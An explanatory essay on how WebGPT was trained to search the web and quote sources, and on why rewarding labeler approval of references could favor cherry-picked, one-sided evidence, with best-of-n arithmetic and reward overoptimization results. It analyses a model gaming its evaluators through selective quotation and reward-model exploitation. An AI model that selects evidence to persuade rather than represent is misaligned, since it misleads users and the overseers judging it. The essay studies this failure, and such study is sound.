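# Persuasive citations and evaluator trust in WebGPT

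## How WebGPT searched, quoted and learned from human comparisons

WebGPT was a question-answering system that OpenAI described in December 2021. It searched the web through a text-only browser, wrote an answer of about a paragraph, and attached passages copied from the pages it had visited. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) calls these passages references. The researchers required them so that the people judging the answers could check facts without researching every question themselves. The system was then trained on those judgments. The researchers warned that this gives a model an incentive to pick references its judges will find convincing, even when those references are not a fair sample of the evidence.

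WebGPT was a research prototype and its scores date from 2021, but search with citations is now an ordinary feature of AI assistants. Even free users of ChatGPT have it, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, and it is available for Claude through Anthropic's *Web search tool*.

### GPT-3 and the text-only browser

WebGPT started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, predicting each from the text before it. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. When GPT-3 answers a question without outside sources, it relies only on its parameters, and OpenAI noted that it tends to "hallucinate" on tasks that require obscure facts about the world.

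Earlier projects that connected a language model to a collection of documents had mostly worked on finding better documents. Nakano and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing search engine to find documents and focused on teaching a model to use it well, which people can do and a model can copy. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of specialized examples) in versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

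GPT-3 handles only text, so the browser had to be text-based. At each step, the software gave the model a written summary containing the question, the passages quoted so far, the past actions, part of the current page with its links numbered, and the number of actions left. The model then issued a single command. The software carried it out and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of the earlier steps.

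Nakano and colleagues print the summary from one episode after four actions. The question is how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The model has searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", opened a page from a website about birds, quoted a sentence and returned to the search results. The quotation, now stored as a reference, claims that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The model has 96 actions left and could open another result, scroll, look for a phrase on the page, run a new search, quote again or stop.

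To use the quote command, the model had to output a stretch of text, and the software checked that the text appeared on the current page, ignoring case and spacing. If it did, the software saved the extract with the page's title and domain name. The model therefore could not invent a reference, but it was free to choose which genuine passages to keep.

Browsing ended when the model issued the command to stop, ran out of actions, or reached a limit on the total length of its references. The model could also end an episode without answering by marking the question as nonsense or controversial. Otherwise, if there was at least one reference, the software gave the model only the question and the saved references, and the model wrote its answer. A fact from an unquoted passage could therefore reach the answer only if it was already stored in GPT-3's parameters.

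To answer a randomly chosen question about why society decided that certain words are "bad", the largest WebGPT model collected five references from three websites. Its answer explains that each word has its own history, that bad words tend to concern things people avoid discussing in public, and that people use them when emotions run high. Bracketed numbers link these points to references, all of which come from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The answer stays close to the page's wording, repeating the phrase "parts of our lives that we don't like talking about in public" almost unchanged.

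Nakano and colleagues removed links to Reddit and Quora so that WebGPT could not copy answers from them, and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer. The model could search Bing and follow existing links, but could not fill in forms or edit pages.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3's original training did not cover the browser's commands, so the researchers first collected examples of people using the browser. They built a graphical version with essentially the same information and actions, and paid contractors to answer questions with it. The contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, which took an average of 15 minutes each.

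A model that copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are, and copying does not train it directly to give good answers. The second dataset, of about 21,500 comparisons, was meant to do that. In each comparison, a paid labeler read two answers to the same question, each with its own references, and judged which was better. Labelers followed a detailed procedure that centered on whether the references supported the claims, but training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equally good. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours.

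ELI5, a dataset that Fan, Jernite and colleagues introduced in *ELI5* (2019), supplied the questions for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. It holds 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations and get answers several sentences long. The remaining questions came from trivia, school science and a few other sources.

Fifty-six contractors supplied nearly all of the data, and the five most active supplied about half. When two labelers judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference. The recorded preferences are therefore noisy, and they reflect the habits of a few dozen people, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree.

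### Imitation, reward model, reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Nakano and colleagues used the data in four ways. The simplest was imitation, or behavior cloning, in which they trained GPT-3 to produce the command that a human demonstrator had issued in the same situation. Imitation alone produced a model that could search, quote and answer.

They then trained a reward model, a model that predicts as a single score how much labelers will like an answer. They took the imitation model, removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and trained what remained to output one number for a question together with an answer and its references. If two answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

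$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the predicted probability of the answer the labeler chose, with a tie counting as half a preference for each answer. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

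A reward model is useful because it can quickly score thousands of answers, whereas a labeler needs ten minutes to compare two. This makes it possible to search for answers that score well, and WebGPT's builders tried two ways of doing so.

One was reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. With a reward model built from human judgments as the source of the reward, the method goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI had used it on language models before. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four continuations of a text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used pairs of summaries, and WebGPT followed their recipe closely. The quantity that training maximizes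 is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on input $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, gives its outputs a higher probability than the original imitation model, $\pi_0$, does, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps the new model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In WebGPT the score came only at the end of an episode, so one number had to reward the searching, the choice of quotations and the writing together.

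The other way was best-of-*n*, also called rejection sampling, which needed no further training. The model produced *n* answers to the same question, and the system kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The model browsed separately for each answer, so the reward model compared different sets of references as well as different wordings. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, suggests that visiting many more websites was part of why the method worked so well.

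The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations because it added little to best-of-*n*. To make good use of computing power, they used best-of-4 with the smallest model, best-of-16 with the middle one and best-of-64 with the largest. The headline results come from the largest, the 175-billion-parameter imitation model with best-of-64.

### The 2021 results

In the first test, labelers compared the model's answers with those written by the human demonstrators it had learned from, who used the same browser. The questions were held out from training, and both sets of answers included references. Labelers preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should score near 50%, so Nakano and colleagues took the margin as a sign that human feedback had helped, though they granted that an imitator might exceed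 50% just by being less erratic than the people it copies. The two sets of answers were about equal in factual accuracy.

This test used the same procedure as the comparisons that had trained the reward model, so it is a fair measure of whether training achieved its aim of winning human judges' approval. It is weaker evidence that the answers were correct.

A second test compared the model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit answers seldom carry citations, so the researchers removed all citations and references from the model's answers. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions and asked them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. These judges preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for an earlier system on the same task. The appearance of citations cannot explain the 69%, since the judges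 saw none. Nakano and colleagues nevertheless gave more weight to the comparison with demonstrators. Reddit answers differ in style, which reveals which answer is the model's, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

The researchers used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) to test whether the model repeated popular errors, which neither of the other tests was built to detect. The benchmark has 817 short questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a superstition or misconception. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false. Because "no comment" meets that standard, the benchmark also records whether an answer is informative.

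| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-3 result in Lin and colleagues | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, 175B best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| Human participant in Lin and colleagues | 94% | 87% |

The right-hand column is the more useful comparison because, with the prompt that did best on truth, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to about half of the questions, while WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer. Lin and colleagues had found that larger models were generally less truthful because they reproduce human misconceptions more fluently, but WebGPT's share of true and informative answers rose with model size.

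A quarter of WebGPT's answers were still false, and some of these were based on very poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the model replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspected that such errors occurred because the model had trained on ELI5 questions, which differed from these questions written to make models answer falsely.

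### Optimizing against a proxy

The researchers also compared two ways of using the reward model with plain imitation. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 system to plain imitation 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model to plain imitation 58% of the time. Both methods optimized for the same score, and Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the difference. Making 64 attempts uses more computing power and reaches more of the web, and the system can evaluate what it found with hindsight. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Finally, the reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation and best-of-n systems, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

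That last possibility is a case of overoptimization, which means pushing a reward model's score so far that it stops tracking what it was built to measure. A reward model is a proxy for the labelers, and it makes mistakes because it is fitted to a limited number of their judgments. Searching harder for high scores turns up good answers, but also more answers that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this in their work on summaries, where they trained a series of models to optimize an early reward model with increasing strength and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to labelers' preferences.

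Mapping that curve in detail with human labelers would have cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans instead. It labeled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller models while watching the gold score. It rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses, in units called nats, how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

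$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from optimizing and the second is the loss from exploiting errors. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and any optimization past that point lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold score and softened the decline.

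On this scale, WebGPT's best-of-64 was mild. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 nats for 64 answers. The largest reinforcement-learning model stopped at about 12 nats, although Gao and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly, because reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same effect. Nakano and colleagues made a more direct check with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well for every *n* they tried up to 64, and they expected it to become too optimistic only at larger values. The 2021 results therefore show no sign that best-of-64 had gone past the peak of labeler approval.

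More comparisons would have bought some further room, but probably not much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the divergence budget $K$ together, and found that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization has no more information to use and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even a small improvement requires many more comparisons. If the law in this simple form held for WebGPT, doubling its 16,000 training comparisons would have raised the ceiling on the gain by about 3.5%.

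All of this work treats the labelers' judgments, or a gold model standing in for them, as the true objective. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law acknowledges that human preferences can themselves fail to measure what people care about, but sets that problem aside. A perfect reward model would match the labelers' judgments exactly, but the labelers could still approve of answers that are false. How far their approval departs from the truth depends on what WebGPT's builders asked them to judge.

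## What labelers judged: support by a source, not truth

Nakano and colleagues asked labelers to judge whether each claim in WebGPT's answers was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. Labelers were not asked to find out whether the answers were true, and they did not have to do their own research. A supported claim is usually true, but it can be false.

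### The comparison procedure

Labelers learned the task from a video and a detailed instruction document. For each comparison, they first read the question and could end the task by flagging it if it made no sense or should not be answered. Otherwise, they read the first answer with its references and rated the trustworthiness of every reference the answer relied on. Next, they marked how much support each claim in the answer had and whether it was relevant to the question. They then evaluated the second answer in the same way.

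The labelers then compared the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence. Finally, they gave one rating for overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers left this last rating to the labeler's judgment but suggested a rough order of priorities: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and then irrelevant material. A labeler who followed this order could prefer a well-referenced answer that didn't address the core question to a correct one with gaps in its references.

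The reward model learned only from the overall rating, with "much better" and "better" merged. Nakano and colleagues tried training it to predict some of the other annotations too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, the full procedure was compulsory in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest labelers could skip everything except the overall rating. Towards the end, the researchers made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory every time. The training data still did not distinguish verdicts based on a careful check of every claim from those based on a quick reading.

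The researchers checked the quality of the labeling by putting contractors through a paid trial and by completing about 100 comparisons themselves that every labeler also had to do. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers agreed with each other.

### The case for judging support

Many claims in a paragraph-long answer are technical, subjective or vague, and establishing whether each is true would require open-ended research. Two labelers would probably find different pages and weigh them differently. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is much easier. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging support makes the feedback more accurate, and also less noisy, because researchers can write an unambiguous procedure for it. They added that references make the system more transparent, since users can check the sources themselves.

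The strongest argument for judging support by a source is that, without references, a labeler with ten minutes and no expertise would have been guessing at the truth. Training on such guesses would reward confident, plausible invention. With references, a labeler who cannot verify a medical claim can still recognize a hospital's website, read what it says, and rely on the work of the people who wrote it. This should lead to the right verdict in most cases because, as Lin and colleagues observed when they set the standard of truth for TruthfulQA, true factual claims usually have reliable public evidence behind them.

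Hiring experts would not have removed the difficulty either. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid people with degrees in one of seven fields to compare pairs of answers in that field. The experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question and still often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. However, they were judging which answer was better overall, and much of their disagreement came from valuing different qualities rather than disputing facts.

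Later evidence also suggests that judging support is a fairly well-defined task. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) evaluated systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them, and found good agreement between human judgments of support and those of the language model GPT-4o. Where the two disagreed, an independent human judge sided more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

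WebGPT itself provides less evidence. Nakano and colleagues did not report how often labelers agreed when judging truth directly, so the size of the reduction in noise is unknown. They also mention that labelers had difficulty spotting subtle hallucinations, which suggests that checking an answer against its references was easier than independent research but still not easy.

WebGPT's comparisons used support in place of a separate check on correctness, whereas older evaluations of question-answering systems had checked both. *QA Judgments*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes judges who assessed whether a response was correct and whether the document it came from supported it. An otherwise correct response without support counted as wrong under "strict" scoring and correct under "lenient" scoring.

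### Truth, support, reliability and fairness

Four properties are easy to run together when an answer comes with citations:

- **Truth:** the claim describes the world as it is.
- **Support:** the cited page, if one accepts it, gives sufficient grounds for the claim.
- **Reliability:** the page is a trustworthy source on the subject.
- **Fairness:** the quotations, taken together, would leave a reader with about the same view as all the relevant evidence would.

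WebGPT's definition of "supported" combines support with reliability and makes an exception for common knowledge. It includes neither truth nor fairness.

WebGPT's answer that a wish can come true "by the power of thought" is false and relied on a poor source. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true, so the answer doesn't count as true even if a generous reader might take it as a loose remark about motivation. By the same standard, a statement that holds only within a belief system, such as one about the personalities of Libras, is false. The page may well have supported the answer, though, in the sense that its author made the same claim.

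In this case, a labeler who followed the instructions would have given the source a low rating and marked the claim as unsupported. The error arose because the model had not learned this standard well enough, not because the instructions had a gap. To improve the model, Nakano and colleagues suggested training it on questions chosen to make it fail, with close attention to how labelers judge the trustworthiness of sources.

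A true claim can also lack support. DeepMind's GopherCite, a system similar to WebGPT, was asked to name a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire that has a rugby league team. It correctly answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the town's team. The quotation didn't mention West Yorkshire or the river, and raters marked the answer as unsupported.

An answer can present evidence unfairly even when nothing else is wrong with it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), which introduced GopherCite, gives the example of an answer that cites a scientific study. The citation could seem convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate the result. The study exists, the quotation is exact, and the journal may be a good one. The failed replications appear nowhere in the answer or its references,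 so even someone who read both carefully would not find them.

A WebGPT labeler who knew the subject could have marked down a one-sided answer in the overall rating, but labelers seem to have done this less often than experts. Xu and colleagues recorded which qualities were mentioned in 50 written justifications from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's labelers. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the labelers'. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and labelers in 20, and the labelers usually judged it by checking statements against the references. The labelers were more likely than the experts to base their choice on conciseness and specific detail, which a non-expert can assess.

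One expert, comparing two answers about why people go bald on top, preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes, but noted that both left out genetics. A labeler with only a few passages about hormones would have had nothing to prompt them to notice the omission. The comparison between experts and labelers is rough, because they judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any given quality.

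### GopherCite

Menick and colleagues offer the clearest measurement of how far a source's support for an answer can differ from the answer's truth. They built GopherCite on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search unchanged, read long extracts from the results, and produced a short answer followed by a single quotation. The software restricted the model's output so that the quotation matched the page word for word.

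Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. This standard of support was stricter than WebGPT's in some respects, because raters had to reject an answer if they knew it was false or needed any further information to be convinced. It was more lenient about the reliability of sources. Menick and colleagues told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and they gave the model pages from the search results without screening out untrustworthy ones. They also made more use of the detailed judgments in training, by teaching their reward model to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible, as well as which of two answers a rater would prefer.

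On 115 factual questions, raters found GopherCite's best answers both supported and plausible 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for answers and passages that human annotators selected. On 121 questions from ELI5, the figure was 67%. The researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which probably made them easier to answer from a source. The system could decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the rates rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on ELI5.

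Results on TruthfulQA were very different. Menick and colleagues had the same GopherCite answers judged once with the quotations, for support and plausibility, and once without them, against the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

| | Supported and plausible | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotations | – | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

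Since 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were true, at least 37% were supported and plausible without being true. The model's share of true answers on these questions fell after it learned to quote evidence, at least partly because GopherCite almost always gave a substantive answer, while Gopher more often gave answers that counted as true because they asserted nothing. WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark, with 54% of its answers true and informative, but the two systems differed in their underlying models, their use of search and their raters, so the gap cannot be attributed to WebGPT's attention to reliable sources.

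When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of these ratings.

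Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem with supporting answers by quotation. If no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, no quotation supports the true answer, while the false answer has one close enough for a rater to accept. Some true claims do not fit into a quotation. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing the occupation of every president. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and they presented quotation as one tool to use alongside others.

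WebGPT's exception for common knowledge would help in the Red Bull example, because a labeler could accept without a source that the drink does not give people wings. But the exception relies on the labeler's own beliefs, and a misconception that most people share can easily pass for common knowledge. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions about such misconceptions.

### Imitative and non-imitative falsehoods

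False answers can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Lin and colleagues distinguished non-imitative from imitative falsehoods, and Nakano and colleagues later adapted the distinction. A non-imitative falsehood is a mistake that training did not reward, as when GPT-3 was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned its training data better would make fewer such mistakes. When GPT-3 replied that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it produced an imitative falsehood, because it was repeating something people often write. Learning the same data better makes this kind of falsehood more likely.

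Lin and colleagues defined imitative falsehoods as false answers that are probable in the text a model learned from. Nakano and colleagues broadened the definition to any false statement that the training objective rewards, even with unlimited data and computing power. Non-imitative falsehoods, which include most hallucinations, occur because a model falls short of its objective.

The WebGPT paper concludes from the TruthfulQA results that WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3. It attributes this to a preference for reliable sources, which came from both Bing's filtering and the labeling instructions. It suggests that WebGPT also produced fewer non-imitative falsehoods, but reports no direct test because labelers had trouble spotting them. Instead, it cites earlier research finding that looking up documents reduces hallucination, and notes that WebGPT's factual accuracy on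 ELI5 was about equal to that of the human demonstrators. The remaining non-imitative errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

A misleading selection of true quotations does not fit neatly into either category, because both cover false statements, while every quotation may be exact and every sentence of the answer true. If the answer draws a false conclusion from the selection, the category of that conclusion depends on how the selection came about. A model might miss the contrary evidence because it ran out of actions or never opened the right page. That would be a failure to do what training rewarded, and a more capable model would fail this way less often.

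Alternatively, the model might leave the evidence out because labelers rate answers higher without it. The conclusion would then be an imitative falsehood in the broader sense, even though the model was not imitating anyone, and a more capable model would produce more of these falsehoods. Nakano and colleagues warned of this kind of incentive and reported early signs of it, but they did not measure how often it happened. More data and computing power would help in the first case but could make the second worse.

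### Proposed standards for judging truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published two months before the WebGPT paper, considered how a society might hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness. It calls a system broadly truthful if it does not lie or use true statements to mislead, communicates clearly, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. A narrowly truthful system only has to avoid stating falsehoods. Evans and colleagues wanted systems to be broadly truthful but proposed enforcing the narrow standard, because vague criteria make violations hard to recognize and judge fairly. A one-sided set of accurate quotations would violate the broad standard but could satisfy the narrow one.

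Even the narrow standard needs adjusting, since no one can always tell what is false. Evans and colleagues proposed that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. An evaluator would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known about the subject, including facts that came to light later. The evaluator would then judge whether the system should have recognized this, for example by comparing its statement with other AI systems' answers in the same situation. The wish answer would probably fail both tests, because its claim is false and GPT-3 had answered the same question with "I have no comment".

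Evans and colleagues suggested penalizing overconfidence on questions where well-informed people disagree. A flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent, while a hedged one acknowledging the disagreement would be acceptable. They also wanted evaluators to have ample resources, hear evidence from the system's developers, and treat many of their verdicts as provisional. Cheap automated checks could handle most statements, leaving time and money to investigate a few thoroughly.

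WebGPT's labelers worked under very different conditions, with about ten minutes per comparison and only the references in front of them. Nakano and colleagues cited these proposals but saw a substantial gap between them and the highly specific criteria needed to train a model efficiently. They had to decide how to rate the trustworthiness of sources, and they did not expect everyone to agree. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI listed other difficult judgment calls, such as which claims are obvious enough to need no support and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. OpenAI doubted that the model had picked up much of this nuance.

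Evans and colleagues also recognized that a system that made only verifiable statements could still cherry-pick its evidence. They suggested that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. This works only if someone thinks to ask such questions and the system answers them truthfully. WebGPT's labelers could not ask any, because they compared two finished answers, each with only the passages the model had selected.

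## Why the training could reward selective quotation

Nakano and colleagues warned that judging answers by their references gives models an incentive to cherry-pick, choosing the passages they "expect labelers to find convincing" whether or not these fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and as questions became harder or more subjective.

The warning takes up only a few sentences of their paper. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it has five premises:

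1. The model chooses which passages the labelers see.
2. The labelers judge the answer from those passages.
3. The reward model learns to predict the labelers' verdicts.
4. Optimization favors answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. Some one-sided sets of quotations convince labelers more than a fair set would.

If all five premises are true, training will sometimes favor a one-sided answer over a fair one, even if no one intends it. Premises 1 to 4 describe how WebGPT worked, though each needs qualifying. Premise 5 is an assumption about people that Nakano and colleagues did not test.

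### What the labelers saw

The model had only partial control over the evidence. Bing determined which pages appeared in the search results, and human demonstrators had taught the model which results to open and what to quote. Even so, Nakano and colleagues found that the model's browsing explained almost as much of the variation in reward-model scores as its writing of the answer. But browsing includes finding useful material in the first place, as well as choosing between favorable and unfavorable passages.

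WebGPT collected its passages before it wrote its answer, so it could not choose quotations to fit an answer it had already written. GopherCite wrote its answer first and its quotation second, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected the reason for the answer. WebGPT could still search for passages that favored an answer GPT-3 was already likely to give.

The labelers had a partial safeguard because each comparison showed two answers with separate references, so evidence missing from one answer might appear in the other. Suppose that 5% of the answers to a question omit an important finding, and that the two answers are independent. A labeler reading an answer that omits the finding would see it in the other answer 95% of the time. If 90% of answers omit it, that falls to 10%. The comparison therefore offers little protection once an omission is common,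 and optimization would make it common if labelers rewarded it. Nakano and colleagues drew the answers from models of various sizes and training methods, which probably added some variety, but all of the models used the same search engine.

The exception for common knowledge also allowed labelers to draw on what they already knew, and a labeler who knew the subject could mark down an answer that left out half of it. Premise 2 is therefore weak for famous topics such as the moon landing, but much stronger for the typical ELI5 question, which someone asked because the explanation is not widely known.

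### What the reward model could learn

Like the labelers, the reward model did not see the search results, the pages the browsing model had opened or the passages left unquoted. It could tell a fair set of quotations from a selective one only by using whatever GPT-3 had already learned about the subject.

The reward model may not have learned anything as subtle as a preference for one-sided evidence. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that all improved with more data beyond that. WebGPT's reward models were trained on about 16,000. But Gao and colleagues used consistent labels from another model, while WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. With labels that noisy, a reward model could easily fail to learn a pattern that affects a small share of comparisons.

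Disagreement among labelers does not remove a preference that most of them share. Aouad and colleagues proved that their scaling law keeps the same form when labels are noisy. They compare every response in a set with every other and score each by the share of its comparisons it wins. As the set grows, the expected gap between the top-scoring response and the truly best one shrinks to zero, because the random errors cancel out.

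The proof assumes that the errors are independent. If most labelers find a tidy, one-sided answer more convincing, their judgments are biased in the same direction, and more comparisons only make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely. This also limits what Nakano and colleagues could learn from their second reward model. It could reveal where the first model mispredicted labelers' preferences, but it was trained on the same kind of judgments and would share any bias in them.

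### Why one-sided evidence might convince better

The best reason to doubt premise 5 is that the instructions to labelers put unsupported information first among the things to consider. A model that quoted unreliable sources, or claimed more than its quotations supported, should have lost comparisons. For questions with a settled answer, the most convincing evidence is usually also representative, because most reliable pages agree.

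However, the penalty for unsupported claims does not apply to an answer that quotes good sources accurately but leaves others out, and it could count against a fairer answer. In an invented example, two answers address whether standing desks relieve back pain. The first says that they do and quotes two trials that found relief. The second quotes the same two trials and a third that found no effect, then adds that all three were too small to settle the matter. If none of the quoted passages mentions the size of the trials, that last claim is unsupported and could be penalized.

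The remark about size is now the only unsupported claim in either answer. A labeler who followed the suggested order would first mark down the fairer answer for that claim. The labeler might then decide that the one-sided answer answered the core question more directly, and would count the third trial only as additional helpful information. A model trained on many such judgments would learn to leave out caveats that are hard to source.

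The final rating was a matter of judgment, so a labeler who had just read about the third trial might instead distrust the answer that omitted it. Finding out which reaction was more common would take data, and the answer probably depends on the topic. Evidence on a contested subject is mixed, so a selective answer can look much cleaner than a fair one. This fits the expectation that subjective questions would make the problem worse.

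GopherCite provides some related evidence. On ELI5 questions, its reinforcement-learning version gave a supported and plausible answer 46% of the time with one attempt and 67% of the time with best-of-16. But raters found a smaller share of its answers plausible as the number of candidates grew, so choosing more strictly by score improved support while reducing plausibility. Because plausibility differs from fairness, this shows only that such a trade-off is possible. Menick and colleagues also reported that their models could "select misleading evidence even from authoritative corpora", but did not measure how often.

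### How best-of-n can amplify a rare trait

WebGPT's optimization was mild by the usual measure. The arithmetic below shows why mild optimization can still matter, even though it seems to weaken premise 4. The numbers are invented, since nobody measured how many of WebGPT's answers were one-sided.

Suppose that 5% of the answers the model produces to a question are one-sided, and that the reward model always scores these above the rest. Best-of-*n* will then return a one-sided answer whenever the *n* attempts include at least one. The chance that a single attempt is not one-sided is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* attempts avoid it is $0.95^n$. With $p$ for the share of one-sided answers, the chance of ending up with one is

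$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula to explain the method's benefits. If a model is right only 10% of the time, choosing perfectly among 50 attempts gives a correct answer 99.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that the selection favors, good or bad.

One-sided answers would not realistically win every time, so the third column of the table below assumes that they score one point higher on average, which corresponds to a 73% preference. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The last column assumes that labelers dislike one-sided answers enough to always score them lowest.

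| Answers sampled | One-sided answers always score highest | They score one point higher on average | They always score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 56% | 19% | practically 0% |
| 64 | 96% | 29% | practically 0% |

Even the moderate preference makes one-sided answers almost six times as common at best-of-64. If labelers reliably spotted and penalized such answers, the same procedure would almost eliminate them, as the last column shows.

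The result also depends on the model giving both one-sided and fair answers to the same question. If it gave only one-sided answers to 5% of questions and only fair answers to the rest, the overall share of one-sided answers would stay at 5% however many answers best-of-*n* sampled. The model would give only one-sided answers to a question if Bing returned only one side of the evidence.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law points out that if a system keeps sampling until it gets an answer of a certain kind, the divergence from the original model is the negative logarithm of that kind's original probability. For a kind that makes up 5% of answers, this is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0 nats, slightly less than the 3.2 nats for best-of-64. So an amount of optimization that is small on Gao and colleagues' scale is enough, if aimed entirely at one trait, to make a trait found in one in twenty answers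 appear in all of them.

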